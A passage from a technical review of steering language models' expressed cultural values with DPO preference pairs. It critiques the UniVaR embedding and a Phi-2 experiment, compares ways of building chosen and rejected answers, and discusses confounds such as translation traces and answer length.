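The first factor, $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$, determines the values a model expresses, and the second determines everything else, including grammar and style. Ideally, an embedding $Z$ would contain as much information as possible about $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$ and nothing else. Because $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$ can't be observed, the researchers instead treated each combination of model and language as having its own values, so ChatGPT in Chinese and ChatGPT in English counted separately. They trained the embedding to place two sets of questions and answers from the same combination close together and sets from other combinations further away.

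This is contrastive learning, and the loss works like a multiple-choice test. In a batch of $B$ combinations, let $z_i$ and $z_i'$ be the embeddings of the two sets from combination $i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j')/\tau\big)}$$

Here "sim" is a measure of similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for $z_i$ out of $B$ candidates. With four equally similar candidates, the fraction is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the right partner scores 3 (after division by $\tau$) and the other three score 0, the fraction rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14.

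Values enter this formula only through the choice of questions. Any feature that is consistent across a model's answers in one language and differs from the others will lower the loss, whether it is respect for elders or frequent use of numbered lists. In the paper's theory, $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \vartheta_{\text{value}})$ is the information that two sets of answers share for reasons other than values. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding retains this information, but they hope the term is small. In the first version of the paper, they argued that phrasing and word choice would be independent from one answer to the next, so training would discard them.

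That assumption looks doubtful. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned ordinary text embedding models on the output of language models and found that they could tell with very high accuracy which model had written a text. This held across different sets of prompts and different groups of models. Models evidently have writing habits that carry over from one answer to the next. UniVaR is also an ordinary text embedding model (Nomic Embed, 137 million parameters) fine-tuned to tell the sources of answers apart.

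### How well the embedding passed its tests

The main test was to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer, given the question and answer in English. The questions came from ValuePrism and three established questionnaires. Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared UniVaR with seven ordinary embeddings on this test and on two others meant to show what UniVaR ignores.

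| Test | UniVaR | Ordinary embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Model and language, value-laden questions, by nearest neighbours | 20.37% | 1.03–4.03% |
| The same, with a trained linear classifier | 18.67% | 4.73–11.76% |
| Model and language, questions not about values | 2.55% | 2.64–6.58% |
| Original language of a translated sentence | 8.43% | 12.34–17.59% |
| The same, in question-and-answer form | 17.12% | 13.75–26.97% |

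UniVaR's accuracy on the first test is about 20%, compared with 0.78% for guessing. The test is hard because it uses a single answer at a time and counts mistaking ChatGPT's Chinese for another model's Chinese as an error. UniVaR may be much better at separating Chinese from English answers in general, which is what the Phi-2 experiment needed, but there is no separate figure for that. Its lead over ordinary embeddings shrinks when a classifier can learn which of the numbers in an embedding matter (the second row), so ordinary embeddings also contain a fair amount of the information that identifies a source.

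*CALM* (2026), which proposes a culturally aware language model, reuses the test and repeats UniVaR's scores. A high score shows that UniVaR can tell sources apart, but further evidence is needed to conclude that it does so by their values.

The third row of the table is the best such evidence. Its questions were requests such as implementing a search algorithm in Python, where values should hardly affect the answer. Ordinary embeddings did no worse on these than on value-laden questions, but UniVaR's accuracy fell from about 20% to about 2.6%. If UniVaR had learned only general writing habits, one would expect it to recognise a model from its Python as well.

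However, UniVaR may be detecting writing habits rather than values. Its training data consisted entirely of answers to value-laden questions, and many writing habits appear only in such answers. For example, a model might open every reply to a dilemma by noting that it is an AI assistant, or close by advising the user to see a professional, but it has no reason to do either when it writes code. A detector of such phrases would also do well on dilemmas and badly on Python. In a preprint of the paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues wrote that artefacts of writing style and translation partially affect UniVaR.

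The last two rows concern translationese, the traces that translation leaves in a text. The researchers tried to identify the original language of European Parliament speeches from their English versions. Low accuracy is the desired result, and UniVaR scored lower than all seven ordinary embeddings when it received only the sentence. Its accuracy doubled when the input was in question-and-answer form, which it was trained on, and it then scored higher than one of the seven.

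Unfortunately, the European Parliament debates don't include Chinese. The translation software also did worse on Chinese than on most European languages. On a standard quality score for translation into English, Chinese got 56.2, against 68.1 for French and 67.4 for German, so the traces of translation are probably stronger in Chinese. The original English answers in UniVaR's training data were never translated, which makes signs of translation a very reliable clue for telling Chinese answers from English ones.

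On the researchers' map of all the answers, those in the same language lay together even when they came from different models. Some of the languages that lie near each other are also culturally close. Chinese, Japanese and Korean form one such group and German, French and Spanish another, while English stands apart, as it does on the Inglehart–Welzel map. This suggests that UniVaR detects something broader than the signature of a single model. In the first version, however, Arabic and Japanese were 0.247 apart on average, closer than Chinese and Japanese (0.304) or German and French (0.324), and shared culture is unlikely to explain that. That version used fewer languages and models, and the later map may not have the problem.

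### How far Phi-2 moved

To track the training, Cahyawijaya and colleagues computed the average position, or centroid, of Phi-2's answers and measured its distance from two fixed centroids, one for models answering in English and one for models answering in Chinese. A smaller distance means greater similarity.

| Training steps | Distance to English | Distance to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 9.72 |
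| 1,000 | 3.79 | 9.46 |
| 3,000 | 8.29 | 5.00 |

The first 1,000 steps brought Phi-2 only 0.26 closer to the Chinese centroid, and the next 2,000 brought it 4.46 closer, about 94% of the total. There is no figure for the 2,000-step mark. Phi-2 ended 5.00 away from the Chinese centroid, roughly half the original distance. This was still further than it had been from the English centroid before training, so it ended up less typical of Chinese answers than it had originally been of English ones.

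The late jump is not suspicious in itself, because DPO multiplies the odds of an answer, and a steady increase in small odds can go unnoticed for a long time. In an invented example, a kind of answer starts with a probability of 1%, and every 1,000 steps multiply its odds by 7.4. Its probability then goes from 1% to 7%, to 36% and to 80%, so most of the visible change comes late. The probability in this example would keep rising after 3,000 steps, and the distance measured in the experiment was also still falling quickly between the last two measurements, so it would be wrong to read its value at 3,000 steps as a limit.

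Phi-2 moved about as far away from one centroid as it moved toward the other, which counts in the experiment's favour. The sum of its distances to the two centroids was nearly constant, at 13.22, 13.25 and 13.29. If the training had only damaged the model's output, its answers would more likely have moved away from both.

The direction of the shift is more reliable than the proportions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe the numbers as Euclidean distances between centroids, but don't say whether they measured them in the full embedding or on the flat map they drew from it. In the first version, the average distance between English and Chinese answers was 0.774, the largest for any pair of languages, so the later numbers are on some other scale. If they come from the flat map, "half the distance" means little, because UMAP, the method used to draw the map, keeps neighbours together but distorts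 long distances.

A centroid also does not show how the answers are spread. Phi-2 could have reached a point between the two languages by giving half of its answers in a fully Chinese manner and leaving the other half unchanged, or by shifting every answer partway, and a user would notice the difference.

### The sample answers

The appendix includes Phi-2's answers to three questions at each stage, shortened here.

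| Question | Before training | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How important is it that friends and family can rely on you? | Not very | Very | Very | Family and friends are inseparable and should help each other |
| How important is it to honour your culture's traditions? | Wants to, but also wants to explore the world | Values them highly, as a link to ancestors | Very, as a source of identity | People must respect and learn traditional culture |
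| Should I laugh at a friend's joke that isn't funny? | No, be honest | Balance the two | Laugh if you like it, otherwise be honest | Don't laugh out loud, but laugh "in the best way" |

Cahyawijaya and colleagues interpret the first row as a move from individualism to benevolence, and the third as a move from personal feeling toward harmony and conformity. The first row shows a clear reversal. The wording of the first two questions suggests that they come from a psychological questionnaire that was not part of the DPO data, so Phi-2's answers seem to have changed even on types of questions it had not been trained on.

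The third row is much less convincing. Before training, Phi-2 already gave respect for other people's feelings as its reason for being honest, and after 2,000 steps it still recommended honesty to someone who doesn't like the joke. The answers after 1,000 steps also don't seem specifically Chinese. An English-speaking assistant could also reply that it is very important for family to be able to rely on you. Phi-2's original answer to that question was three words long, so the change may partly be that the model became chattier and more agreeable. Training on pairs with warm English answers as the chosen ones might have had the same effect.

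Phi-2's English was fluent at 1,000 and 2,000 training steps but had become odd by 3,000. At that point its output included the claims that "there is no friend without family" and that laughing at jokes can "promote the promotion of friendship".

The timing of these changes fits poorly with the distances. In the first two rows, Phi-2 had already reversed its position after 1,000 steps, when its distance to the Chinese centroid had dropped by only 0.26. Between 1,000 and 3,000 steps, its position on those questions hardly changed, its English got worse, and the distance fell by another 4.46. If UniVaR mainly measured the positions a model takes, one would expect the distance to change a lot early and only a little later.

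Three examples that the researchers picked themselves can't settle this. Each is a single answer, and Phi-2 might have answered differently on another try, while the centroids average over many answers. The missing measurement at 2,000 steps would have helped, because Phi-2's sample answers were still in good English at that point. A large drop in the distance by then would have counted against the idea that UniVaR was detecting bad English.

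### Translation as a rival explanation

Cahyawijaya and colleagues don't say whether they translated the chosen answers into English before training Phi-2 on them with DPO. They did translate all non-English answers into English when they built UniVaR.

If every chosen answer was machine-translated into English and every rejected answer was written directly in English by ChatGLM or SeaLLM, Phi-2 would have learned to write like translation software. Training with this loss reinforces any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, and nearly every pair would have differed in translated phrasing, even when both answers gave the same advice. UniVaR's training data had the same imbalance, so it would have placed the trained model closer to Chinese.

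If the preferred responses were left in Chinese for training, DPO raised the probability of Chinese text relative to English text, and Phi-2 may have begun to answer English questions in Chinese. The English in the appendix would then be a translation of its output. That would explain the odd phrasing equally well, but much of the shift would then be a change of language rather than values.

Overtraining is another possible explanation, and the awkward sentences after 3,000 steps could be an early sign of it. The nearly constant sum of the two distances is evidence that overtraining isn't the full explanation, though it may have contributed.

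None of this rules out a change in values. Chinese and English answers to these questions probably sometimes differed in what they recommended, and the reversal after 1,000 steps came in fluent English. But the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones in values, translated phrasing and the habits of two particular models all at once, and UniVaR could have detected any of these differences.

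### A measure trained on the same models

The habits of ChatGLM and SeaLLM are worth considering separately, because these two models wrote the answers that Phi-2 was trained to prefer and were also among the eight models whose answers UniVaR was trained to recognise. (The list of training models gives ChatGLM as ChatGLM-3, also with 6 billion parameters, which is presumably the same model.) All eight answered in English, but only Aya, BLOOMZ, ChatGLM-3 and SeaLLM also answered in Chinese. So half of the models that supplied UniVaR's Chinese training answers also supplied the preferred answers for Phi-2.

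This makes the measurement partly circular. Suppose ChatGLM tends to begin its Chinese answers by restating the question. Training would reinforce UniVaR's use of this pattern, because it helps match one set of ChatGLM's answers with another. If DPO then trained Phi-2 to restate questions too, UniVaR would measure it as closer to Chinese values, even if only its phrasing had changed.

How serious the problem is depends on how similar different models' Chinese answers are. On the researchers' map, answers from models that UniVaR had never trained on still tended to group by language, which they would not do if UniVaR recognised only the signatures of individual models. The problem would also be much less serious if the preference pairs came from models that UniVaR had not trained on. Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept seven models out of UniVaR's training, including ChatGPT and Yi, a Chinese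 and English model, so either of these could have written the pairs.

Even if the measurement avoided this overlap, it would still be unclear whose values the Chinese centroid represents, because the centroid is an average of language models' answers and includes none from Chinese respondents. Cahyawijaya and colleagues note that prompting a model in a culture's main language doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the culture, and that current models lean toward the English-speaking world.

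*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' value profiles with those of national groups and found that advanced models cluster tightly in a region outside the range of human variation. About 91.9% of the gap came from a difference in the average rather than in the spread. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the most uniform national group. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used different models and a different method. But if Chinese-prompted and English-prompted models both lie outside the human range, a model can move from the English-prompted group to the Chinese-prompted group without getting closer to people in China. Checking that requires survey answers from people, which the Phi-2 experiment did not use.

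### What the experiment did not compare

The researchers trained only Phi-2, only from English-language towards Chinese-language values and, as far as the appendix shows, only once. A second model might have started somewhere else on the map. No human raters judged which values the answers expressed. The appendix includes no test of whether Phi-2 could still do arithmetic, write code or state facts correctly after the training, and the odd English at 3,000 steps suggests that such a test might have found some damage. The researchers set aside a fifth of the preference data for testing but report no results for it, and they don't say which questions the distances are based on.

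Repeating the run exactly would be difficult because the code that Cahyawijaya and colleagues released has no folder for the DPO run or its pairs. It covers generating the questions and training, evaluating and using UniVaR. A new version with proper controls would be more useful, and it should take little compute because Phi-2 is small. One control would use pairs that contain the same English answer twice, with the chosen copy translated into Chinese and back. The two copies would express the same values, apart from translation errors, so if Phi-2 still moved from 9.72 to about 5 on the Chinese scale, the distance would be measuring translation rather than values.

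## Building preference pairs from model-generated answers

DPO reinforces any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the answers in the Phi-2 pairs probably differed in style as well as in values. For value tuning, the two answers in a pair should therefore be as similar as possible except in the values they express.

A dataset needs thousands of such pairs, so researchers mostly use language models to write the answers instead of writing them by hand. The main difficulty is getting a model to produce two answers that express different values.

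### Asking the same question in two languages

The simplest method makes use of the fact that some models answer differently in different languages.

1. Collect value-laden questions and translate each one into the target language.
2. Have a model answer every question in both languages.
3. Translate the answers so that both are in the language of the training questions.
4. Discard pairs in which both answers give the same advice.
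5. Mark the answer that came from the target language as chosen.

Suppose a researcher wants to move a model's English answers toward its Chinese ones, and one question is "My father is ill, and I've been offered a job in another city. Should I put my family before my career?" Suppose also that the English answer suggests taking the job and arranging care for the father, while the Chinese answer suggests staying with him. Because the answers disagree, the researcher keeps the pair at the fourth step. The researcher also translates the English answer into Chinese and back, so that both answers have been through translation software.

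Cahyawijaya and colleagues made the Phi-2 pairs similarly, but used two models and reported no check for disagreement. That check matters because a model's answers in a language may not express the values common among that language's speakers. For example, Mistral-7B's answers favoured Chinese social values less in Chinese than in English. If Mistral-7B had generated the answers for the pairs, marking the Chinese ones as chosen would have trained a model away from those values.

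### Instructing a model to take opposite sides

A researcher who already knows which position should win can simply ask for it.

1. Write two instructions that differ only in the position, such as "Hold that family duty comes before a career" and "Hold that a career comes before family duty".
2. Have the same model answer the question under each instruction, in the same language and with the same settings.
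3. Delete the instructions and keep the question with its two answers.
4. Check that each answer takes its assigned side, and mark the one with the target values as chosen.

Deleting the instructions is essential because the trained model should take the position without being told to. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) used the same technique in *Dicta-LM 3.0* to correct their Hebrew models, which sometimes switched language after reading a long web-search result. They added the instruction "Make sure your final response is in Hebrew" (or English) when they generated answers, then removed it from the finished pairs.

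For the question about the ill father, the two methods might produce these pairs.

| | Two languages | Opposite instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Parents' kindness in raising us is hard to repay. Your father needs you now, and there will be other opportunities for work. It is suggested that you stay by his side. | Stay with your father. He looked after you when you needed him, and now it's your turn. Ask the employer whether the job can wait a year. |
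| Rejected | This is a very personal decision. Your career is also important, and you need not feel guilty. You can take the job, arrange care for him and visit often. | Take the job. You've worked for years to get this far, and the offer may not come again. Ask your sister whether she can look after him. |

The pair on the right is cleaner because its answers have the same word count, tone and structure. In the left pair, the rejected answer begins by leaving the decision to the user, so training on that pair could make a model more directive as well as more family-oriented.

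*Icon²* (2025), a paper on generating preference data, warns about pairs in which the chosen answer comes from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and the rejected one from "You are an unhelpful assistant". The two prompts can produce systematic differences between the answers, and DPO may learn those differences even though the prompts are not in the training data. Different sampling settings can have the same effect. Using parallel wording for the two instructions should reduce the problem, since the model is then arguing for an assigned position in both answers.

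A second weakness is that the rejected answer may be something the model would never have said. Say a model gives a balanced answer to this question 90% of the time, a career-first answer 8% of the time and a family-first answer 2% of the time. Training it to prefer family-first answers to career-first ones could remove the 8% and leave most users with the same balanced answer as before. The researcher could add pairs in which the balanced answer is the rejected one, at the price of also teaching the model to be less balanced. (A later section covers an experiment with 9,453 opposed-stance pairs.)

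The researcher also supplies the positions. "Family before career" may be a fair summary of what many people in a culture think, or it may be a stereotype, and no step in the procedure checks which it is.

### Starting from written rules

Writing the target values down as rules first can make them less dependent on a single researcher's guess. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, compiled 257,609 "rules of thumb" for China. Each rule is a judgement about an action, such as "Surrogacy is unethical". They sorted the rules under the twelve "core socialist values", the Chinese state's official list, and under 50 narrower values derived from them. Forty trained annotators reviewed 36,000 of the rules, with two people checking each one, and language models helped check the rest.

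To turn the rules into training data, Wu and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. Pick one of the 50 values, a matching rule and a type of situation, such as a request for advice or a conflict between values.
2. Have a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write a user's question that brings the rule into play.
3. Give the teacher only the question, in a separate call, and have it write the answer.
4. Train the student model on the question and answer, without showing it the rule.

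This produces single answers for supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. To make pairs, a researcher could add a rejected answer to each question, such as the student model's answer from before training.

The teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is given the rule only when it writes the question, so its answers express its default values. When Wu and colleagues also gave it the rule for writing the answer, the student's score on CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgement, hardly changed (84.60 against 84.86, in a single run). The choice of questions mattered much more. For a comparison set of 5,000 examples, the teacher wrote questions from the name of a value alone, and these were more repetitive. It answered both these and the rule-based questions without being given a rule. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.89 before training, 53.13 after training on the comparison set and 65.95 after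 training on the rule-based questions.

C-VARC also contains material closer to preference pairs. Wu and colleagues searched it for conflicting rules, found 80,901 pairs and had a model write five dilemmas for each pair, with one option following each rule. Marking one option as chosen would give a preference pair. But the automatic search was unreliable, giving "Respect everyone" and "You should respect dogs" a 99% probability of contradicting each other. The dilemmas also lack labels for the option Chinese people would prefer, and a Chinese model's choices are not a safe substitute. In a dilemma between a child's wishes and parental authority, models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance chose the child's wishes, while the American Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose parental authority.

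Many of the rules are not specifically Chinese either. Wu and colleagues paired some of them with opposing rules from English-language collections, then asked models and people to choose between actions that followed each. On drugs (for example, "Do not sell drugs" against "It's fine to sell drugs"), seven models from both countries chose the action that fit the C-VARC rule 99.6% of the time. They differed more on surrogacy, where ByteDance's Doubao chose the C-VARC action in 99% of cases, GPT-4o in 65% and Claude in 53%. A preference pair about surrogacy might therefore shift models' answers, whereas one about selling drugs would teach most models nothing new.

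### Looking for answers typical of one culture

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, build this distinction into the way they generate data. They look for answers that are representative, meaning central to the target culture, and distinctive, meaning unusual elsewhere. Ideally they would pick the questions $x$ and answers $y$ with the highest value of

$$p_c(x,y) - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{c_k}(x,y)$$

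where $p_c$ is the probability of the question and answer in the target culture $c$, the sum runs over $K$ other cultures, and $\gamma$ sets how much distinctiveness counts. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the method replaces them with estimates from language models.

1. Ask a model to answer a question in several roles from the target culture, and also show it answers written for other cultures so that it can avoid them.
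2. Have role-playing "raters" from the target culture score how strongly each answer points to that culture.
3. Compare each answer with sample answers for the target culture and for the others, using a text embedding, and give a higher score to answers that resemble only the target's.
4. Keep the best answer, rewrite the question so that it brings out such answers more clearly, and repeat.

The score in the second step is the change in the rater's belief once it has read the answer:

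$$\Delta_c(y \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

If a rater puts the probability that the culture is Chinese at 0.1 after reading only the question and at 0.4 after also reading the answer, the score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the question already mentions Beijing and the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the score is 0.05. This is sensible, because the score should reward cultural content in the answer rather than in the question. But an answer can also raise the score by mentioning red envelopes or quoting Confucius while giving advice that anyone might give.

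In the conference slides for *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the aim with the question of what a man needs to give a woman when they marry. One answer lists a betrothal gift, the wedding expenses and the main responsibility for money. In another, the couple merge their finances and own property jointly. These answers express different ideas of marriage and could serve directly as the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. More generally, the method's answers for other cultures provide a ready supply of rejected answers.

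According to the researchers, as few as 200 examples are enough to align a model with a culture, and people who compared the data with other cultural datasets rated it higher for accuracy and salience. The main weakness is that the raters are language models playing a role. Wedgwood and colleagues found that role-play brought GPT-5.4's answers only slightly closer to those of real survey respondents. Selecting for distinctive answers may also exaggerate cultural differences. Most people in any culture love their children and dislike being lied to, but answers that express such shared values score poorly, so a model trained only on high-scoring answers might become a caricature of the culture.

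### Sampling many answers and letting a judge rank them

The last method doesn't tell the model what to say.

1. Have the model answer each question many times.
2. Let a judge, usually another language model or a reward model, score every answer.
3. Mark a high-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, built preference pairs from model-generated answers for general answer quality in seven European languages. They had a model write 64 answers to each question and used the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the one with the score closest to two standard deviations below the average. If the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, for example, the rejected answer is the one scoring nearest to 4. Earlier work in English had found that this works better than rejecting the lowest-scoring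 answer.

For values, the judge would have to score something like how much weight an answer gives to family duty. The method can only select among positions that the model already sometimes takes. If a family-first answer has a probability of 10%, 64 samples will almost certainly include at least one. At 1% the chance is 47%, and at 0.1% it is 6%. Judge ranking is therefore poorly suited to the topics where a model most needs to change, unless the researcher also instructs the model to take a side.

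The choice of judge also determines which answers count as better, and a judge built to score answer quality will mostly favour competence. In one example from *CROCO*, the question was about a drain plug, and the answer scoring two standard deviations below the average was about self-driving vehicles. A pair containing that answer can teach a model to stay on the subject, but not what to value.

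### Differences other than values

Each of these methods can produce chosen and rejected answers that differ in unintended ways. The table lists the most likely differences and a control for each.

| Difference | How it arises | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The chosen answer stays in the target language | Use one language for the question and both answers |
| Translation traces | Only one side goes through translation software | Translate both sides by the same route |
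| Length | The model writes more in one language or for one position | Keep only pairs of similar length |
| Fluency | The model writes one language badly | Score fluency separately and keep pairs with similar scores |
| Refusals | The model declines to advise on one side only | Drop these pairs and report how many there were |
| Generating model | Different models write the two sides | Use one model with the same settings for both |

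The evidence on language comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the two answers in a pair could be in different languages. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, with the question in the language of the chosen answer, in a random language or in the language of the rejected answer. The table shows the change in the model's average score on standard language tests.

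| Language tested | Question matches chosen | Random | Question matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

Asking the question in the same language as the chosen answer worked best in every language except Italian, for which there were few test sets and the results varied widely. This is probably because a French question with a German chosen answer and a French rejected one rewards the model for replying in the wrong language. An English question with a Chinese chosen answer and an English rejected one would do the same. The tests did not measure values, but the finding still matters for steering them because a model that replies in the wrong language is of little use.

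The lengths of the chosen and rejected answers are easy to match, and worth matching because DPO sums changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer. If training makes every token in the chosen answer 1% more probable, the log-ratio rises by about 2 for a 200-token answer and about 4 for a 400-token one. A small change in style therefore lowers the loss more when the chosen answers are long.

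Matching lengths is not enough, though. *More is Less* (2025) examines safety training on pairs whose chosen answers came from an existing dataset and whose rejected answers came from language models. The trained models remained vulnerable to attacks designed to elicit harmful answers. Neither matching the lengths of the two sides nor keeping only pairs that were equally relevant to the question solved the problem. Presumably the two sources differed in many other small ways. Since classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, using a single generator seems safer than trying to remove the differences between two.

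Refusals are harder to handle because declining to give a recommendation can express a value. Cahyawijaya and colleagues, for example, read ChatGPT's refusal to give vaccine advice in English as respect for individual choice. Always marking such answers as rejected may also make the model more likely to give medical advice or answer dangerous requests. Removing them all may make the two sets of answers look more alike than they are. Reporting the number of dropped pairs at least lets readers judge how much is missing.

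Researchers can also test directly for leftover differences by training a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers. They can then try it on answers generated in exactly the same way to questions where values should play almost no part, such as how to boil rice. If the classifier still does much better than chance, it is using some other difference, which the model can also learn during DPO.

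### When style was the target

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained on translation traces in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, which gives some evidence of how much DPO can learn from those traces alone. They wanted models to write more natural Chinese. Llama 3.1, like an English speaker writing in Chinese, used passive constructions and lists joined by "and" more often than Chinese writers do.

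The chosen answers were essays and replies that people had written in Chinese. The rejected answers were the same texts after a model had translated them into English and back, so the two answers in each pair had nearly the same meaning. The researchers measured the word overlap of each pair on a scale from 0 to 1 and kept only pairs between 0.15 and 0.9, because below that range the meaning might have changed and above it the style had hardly changed. This left about 10,000 training pairs for essays and 4,300 for question answering.

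They then measured how far the models' sentence structures were from those in human texts, where a lower number means a closer match. When each model had produced its own rejected answers, the distance in question answering fell from 12.19 to 9.44 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 12.25 to 11.19 for Qwen2-7B. Llama's distance from human texts barely changed for word choice in question answering (28.05 to 28.01) or for sentence structure in essays (12.63 to 12.59). These measures have a margin of up to 5%, so neither difference means much.

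So DPO can change how a model builds its sentences even when both answers have the same content, which makes it more plausible that translated phrasing caused part of Phi-2's shift. Guo and colleagues' pairs were not perfectly controlled either, because people wrote one essay in each pair and a model rewrote the other. The chosen essays were also slightly longer, averaging 564 tokens against 523 for the rejected ones.

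Reading a sample of pairs would probably not reveal this problem. Guo and colleagues tried to collect human ratings of naturalness, but the raters found it hard to judge from single texts. A single passive sentence is unremarkable, and the pattern shows up only over thousands of answers.

### The model's own answers or another model's

The model that generates both answers in a preference pair can be the one being trained or a different one. Zhang and colleagues compared these options. When EuroLLM-9B trained on its own answers, its average score improved in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, trained separately or together), by up to 3.6 points. When it trained on answers from aya-3B, its average score rose by at most 1.7 points and often barely changed or fell slightly.

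A plausible reason for the difference is that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer, which has the most effect if the model was already likely to give such an answer. But aya-3B is also a much smaller model, so its answers may have been worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to where the answers came from rather than to their quality, but this comparison alone can't establish that. The gap was also small when they trained on all seven languages together, with an average change of about +0.4 points using the model's own answers and +0.2 using the borrowed ones.

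Preference pairs for value tuning are hard to build from the model's own answers, because the model rarely gives answers that express the target values. A reasonable compromise is to instruct the model being trained to answer from both sides. Both answers then have the model's own wording and habits, and only the position comes from the instruction.

### How Jais 2 and Dicta-LM 3.0 built their pairs

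Developers of models for particular languages face the same choices on a much larger scale, although they mainly aim to build a helpful assistant. Two such model families from 2026 are the Arabic-centred Jais 2, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the companies Cerebras and Inception, and the Hebrew Dicta-LM 3.0, from the Israeli organisation Dicta.

*Jais 2* (2026) describes more than 200,000 preference pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction-following. The developers took prompts from public preference datasets and rewrote them into better instructions. Their own model answered these, and an unnamed frontier model criticised each answer and supplied a preferred one. They then trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and report better instruction-following in both Arabic and English.

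If the frontier model wrote every chosen answer and Jais 2 wrote every rejected one, knowing which model wrote an answer is enough to tell whether it was chosen. That may be acceptable when the goal is to make a model more like a stronger one, but Jais 2 would also learn the stronger model's stances wherever the two disagree, including on questions about family or religion. The developers collected data on Arabic poetry, Islamic questions, cuisine and dream interpretation, but they used it in the earlier fine-tuning stage.

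The developers of Dicta-LM 3.0 sampled 150,000 English pairs from the public preference data for Tulu 3, an open American model, translated them into Hebrew with their own base model, and trained on both versions. Translating both answers in each pair is a good control for translation traces. For 15% of the data, they also generated an answer with their own 24-billion-parameter chat model and had GPT-4o judge whether it was better than the original preferred answer. They used a few thousand more pairs to train the models to call themselves Dicta-LM and to answer in the user's language.

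### Values in translated data and judge models

Neither account of the preference data mentions a step in which Arabic or Hebrew speakers chose between answers. Translating a pair doesn't change which answer is marked as chosen. Suppose an English dataset contains the question about the ill father, and the preferred answer tells the user to follow their own ambitions. The Hebrew version then trains the model to give that advice in Hebrew, whether or not Hebrew speakers agree with it. Most pairs in a general dataset are about coding, mathematics or the format of an answer and would have little effect on values. Still, Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data could shift a model's stance on immigration without anyone intending it.

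Translated data also limit the topics the model is asked about. An English dataset may contain few questions about betrothal gifts or living with one's in-laws, and translating it won't add any. Even C-VARC has this problem to some extent. Before the final checks, 71,411 of its 262,089 rules, or 27%, came from two English-language collections. Wu and colleagues had a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-72B, remove rules that did not fit their framework. The final corpus still leans toward individual social behaviour, and they attribute this to those collections.

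Judge models raise a similar concern, and the usual accuracy figures do little to settle it. The reward model in *CROCO* learned only from English preferences, yet it picked the better answer 88.2% of the time across 23 other languages. The benchmark uses translated questions and answers, so a high score shows that a judge can recognise the same preferences in another language. This is mostly what one wants for mathematics or safety, but where cultures disagree, a high score could equally mean that the judge applies English speakers' preferences everywhere.

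A researcher can check this directly by giving the judge pairs like the one with opposite instructions, matched in length and tone, and counting how often it picks each side. Showing each pair in both orders guards against a judge that favours the first answer. If the judge picks the career-first answer 80% of the time in Arabic, its rankings will push a model toward putting careers first, even if all the training data is in Arabic. Whether 80% is too high depends on what Arabic speakers would choose, so the researcher also needs ratings from native speakers.

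## Separating the effect of culture from the effect of language

A model trained on preference pairs that each contain a Chinese answer and an English one can learn at least two things, the judgement and the language it is written in. If the language causes most of the change in the model's expressed values, developers could get part of the way to Chinese values by translating existing English pairs into Chinese. If the judgement causes most of the change, they need pairs that contain Chinese judgements.

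Language alone seems to be a poor proxy for culture. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that a model's politically neutral point shifts with the language of the prompt, but a gap between two languages on one topic can shrink or reverse on another. The shifts had no detectable correlation with answers to the World Values Survey, although a comparison of only 16 languages could easily miss a weak one. Because this evidence concerns prompts, separating the two effects in training requires an experiment that varies the preference judgements and the language independently.

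### Four datasets from two groups of judges

Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, ran an early version of that experiment on commonsense morality, the moral standards that most people in a community accept intuitively. The Japanese judgements came from JCommonsenseMorality (JCM), a collection of short sentences that crowd workers in Japan labelled as wrong or not wrong. For example, they considered "reselling merchandise" wrong, but not setting off firecrackers in an empty place. The other judgements came from the commonsense part of ETHICS, which people in the United States, Canada and Great Britain labelled. Jinnai machine-translated each collection into the other language, so both groups' judgements existed in both languages.

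Each of the four training sets had 14,000 sentences. The model had to decide whether each sentence contained a moral error, with the correct verdict as the chosen answer and the opposite verdict as the rejected one. Jinnai trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Both answers are short fixed phrases, so they can hardly differ in tone, length or fluency, which is unusual for preference pairs.

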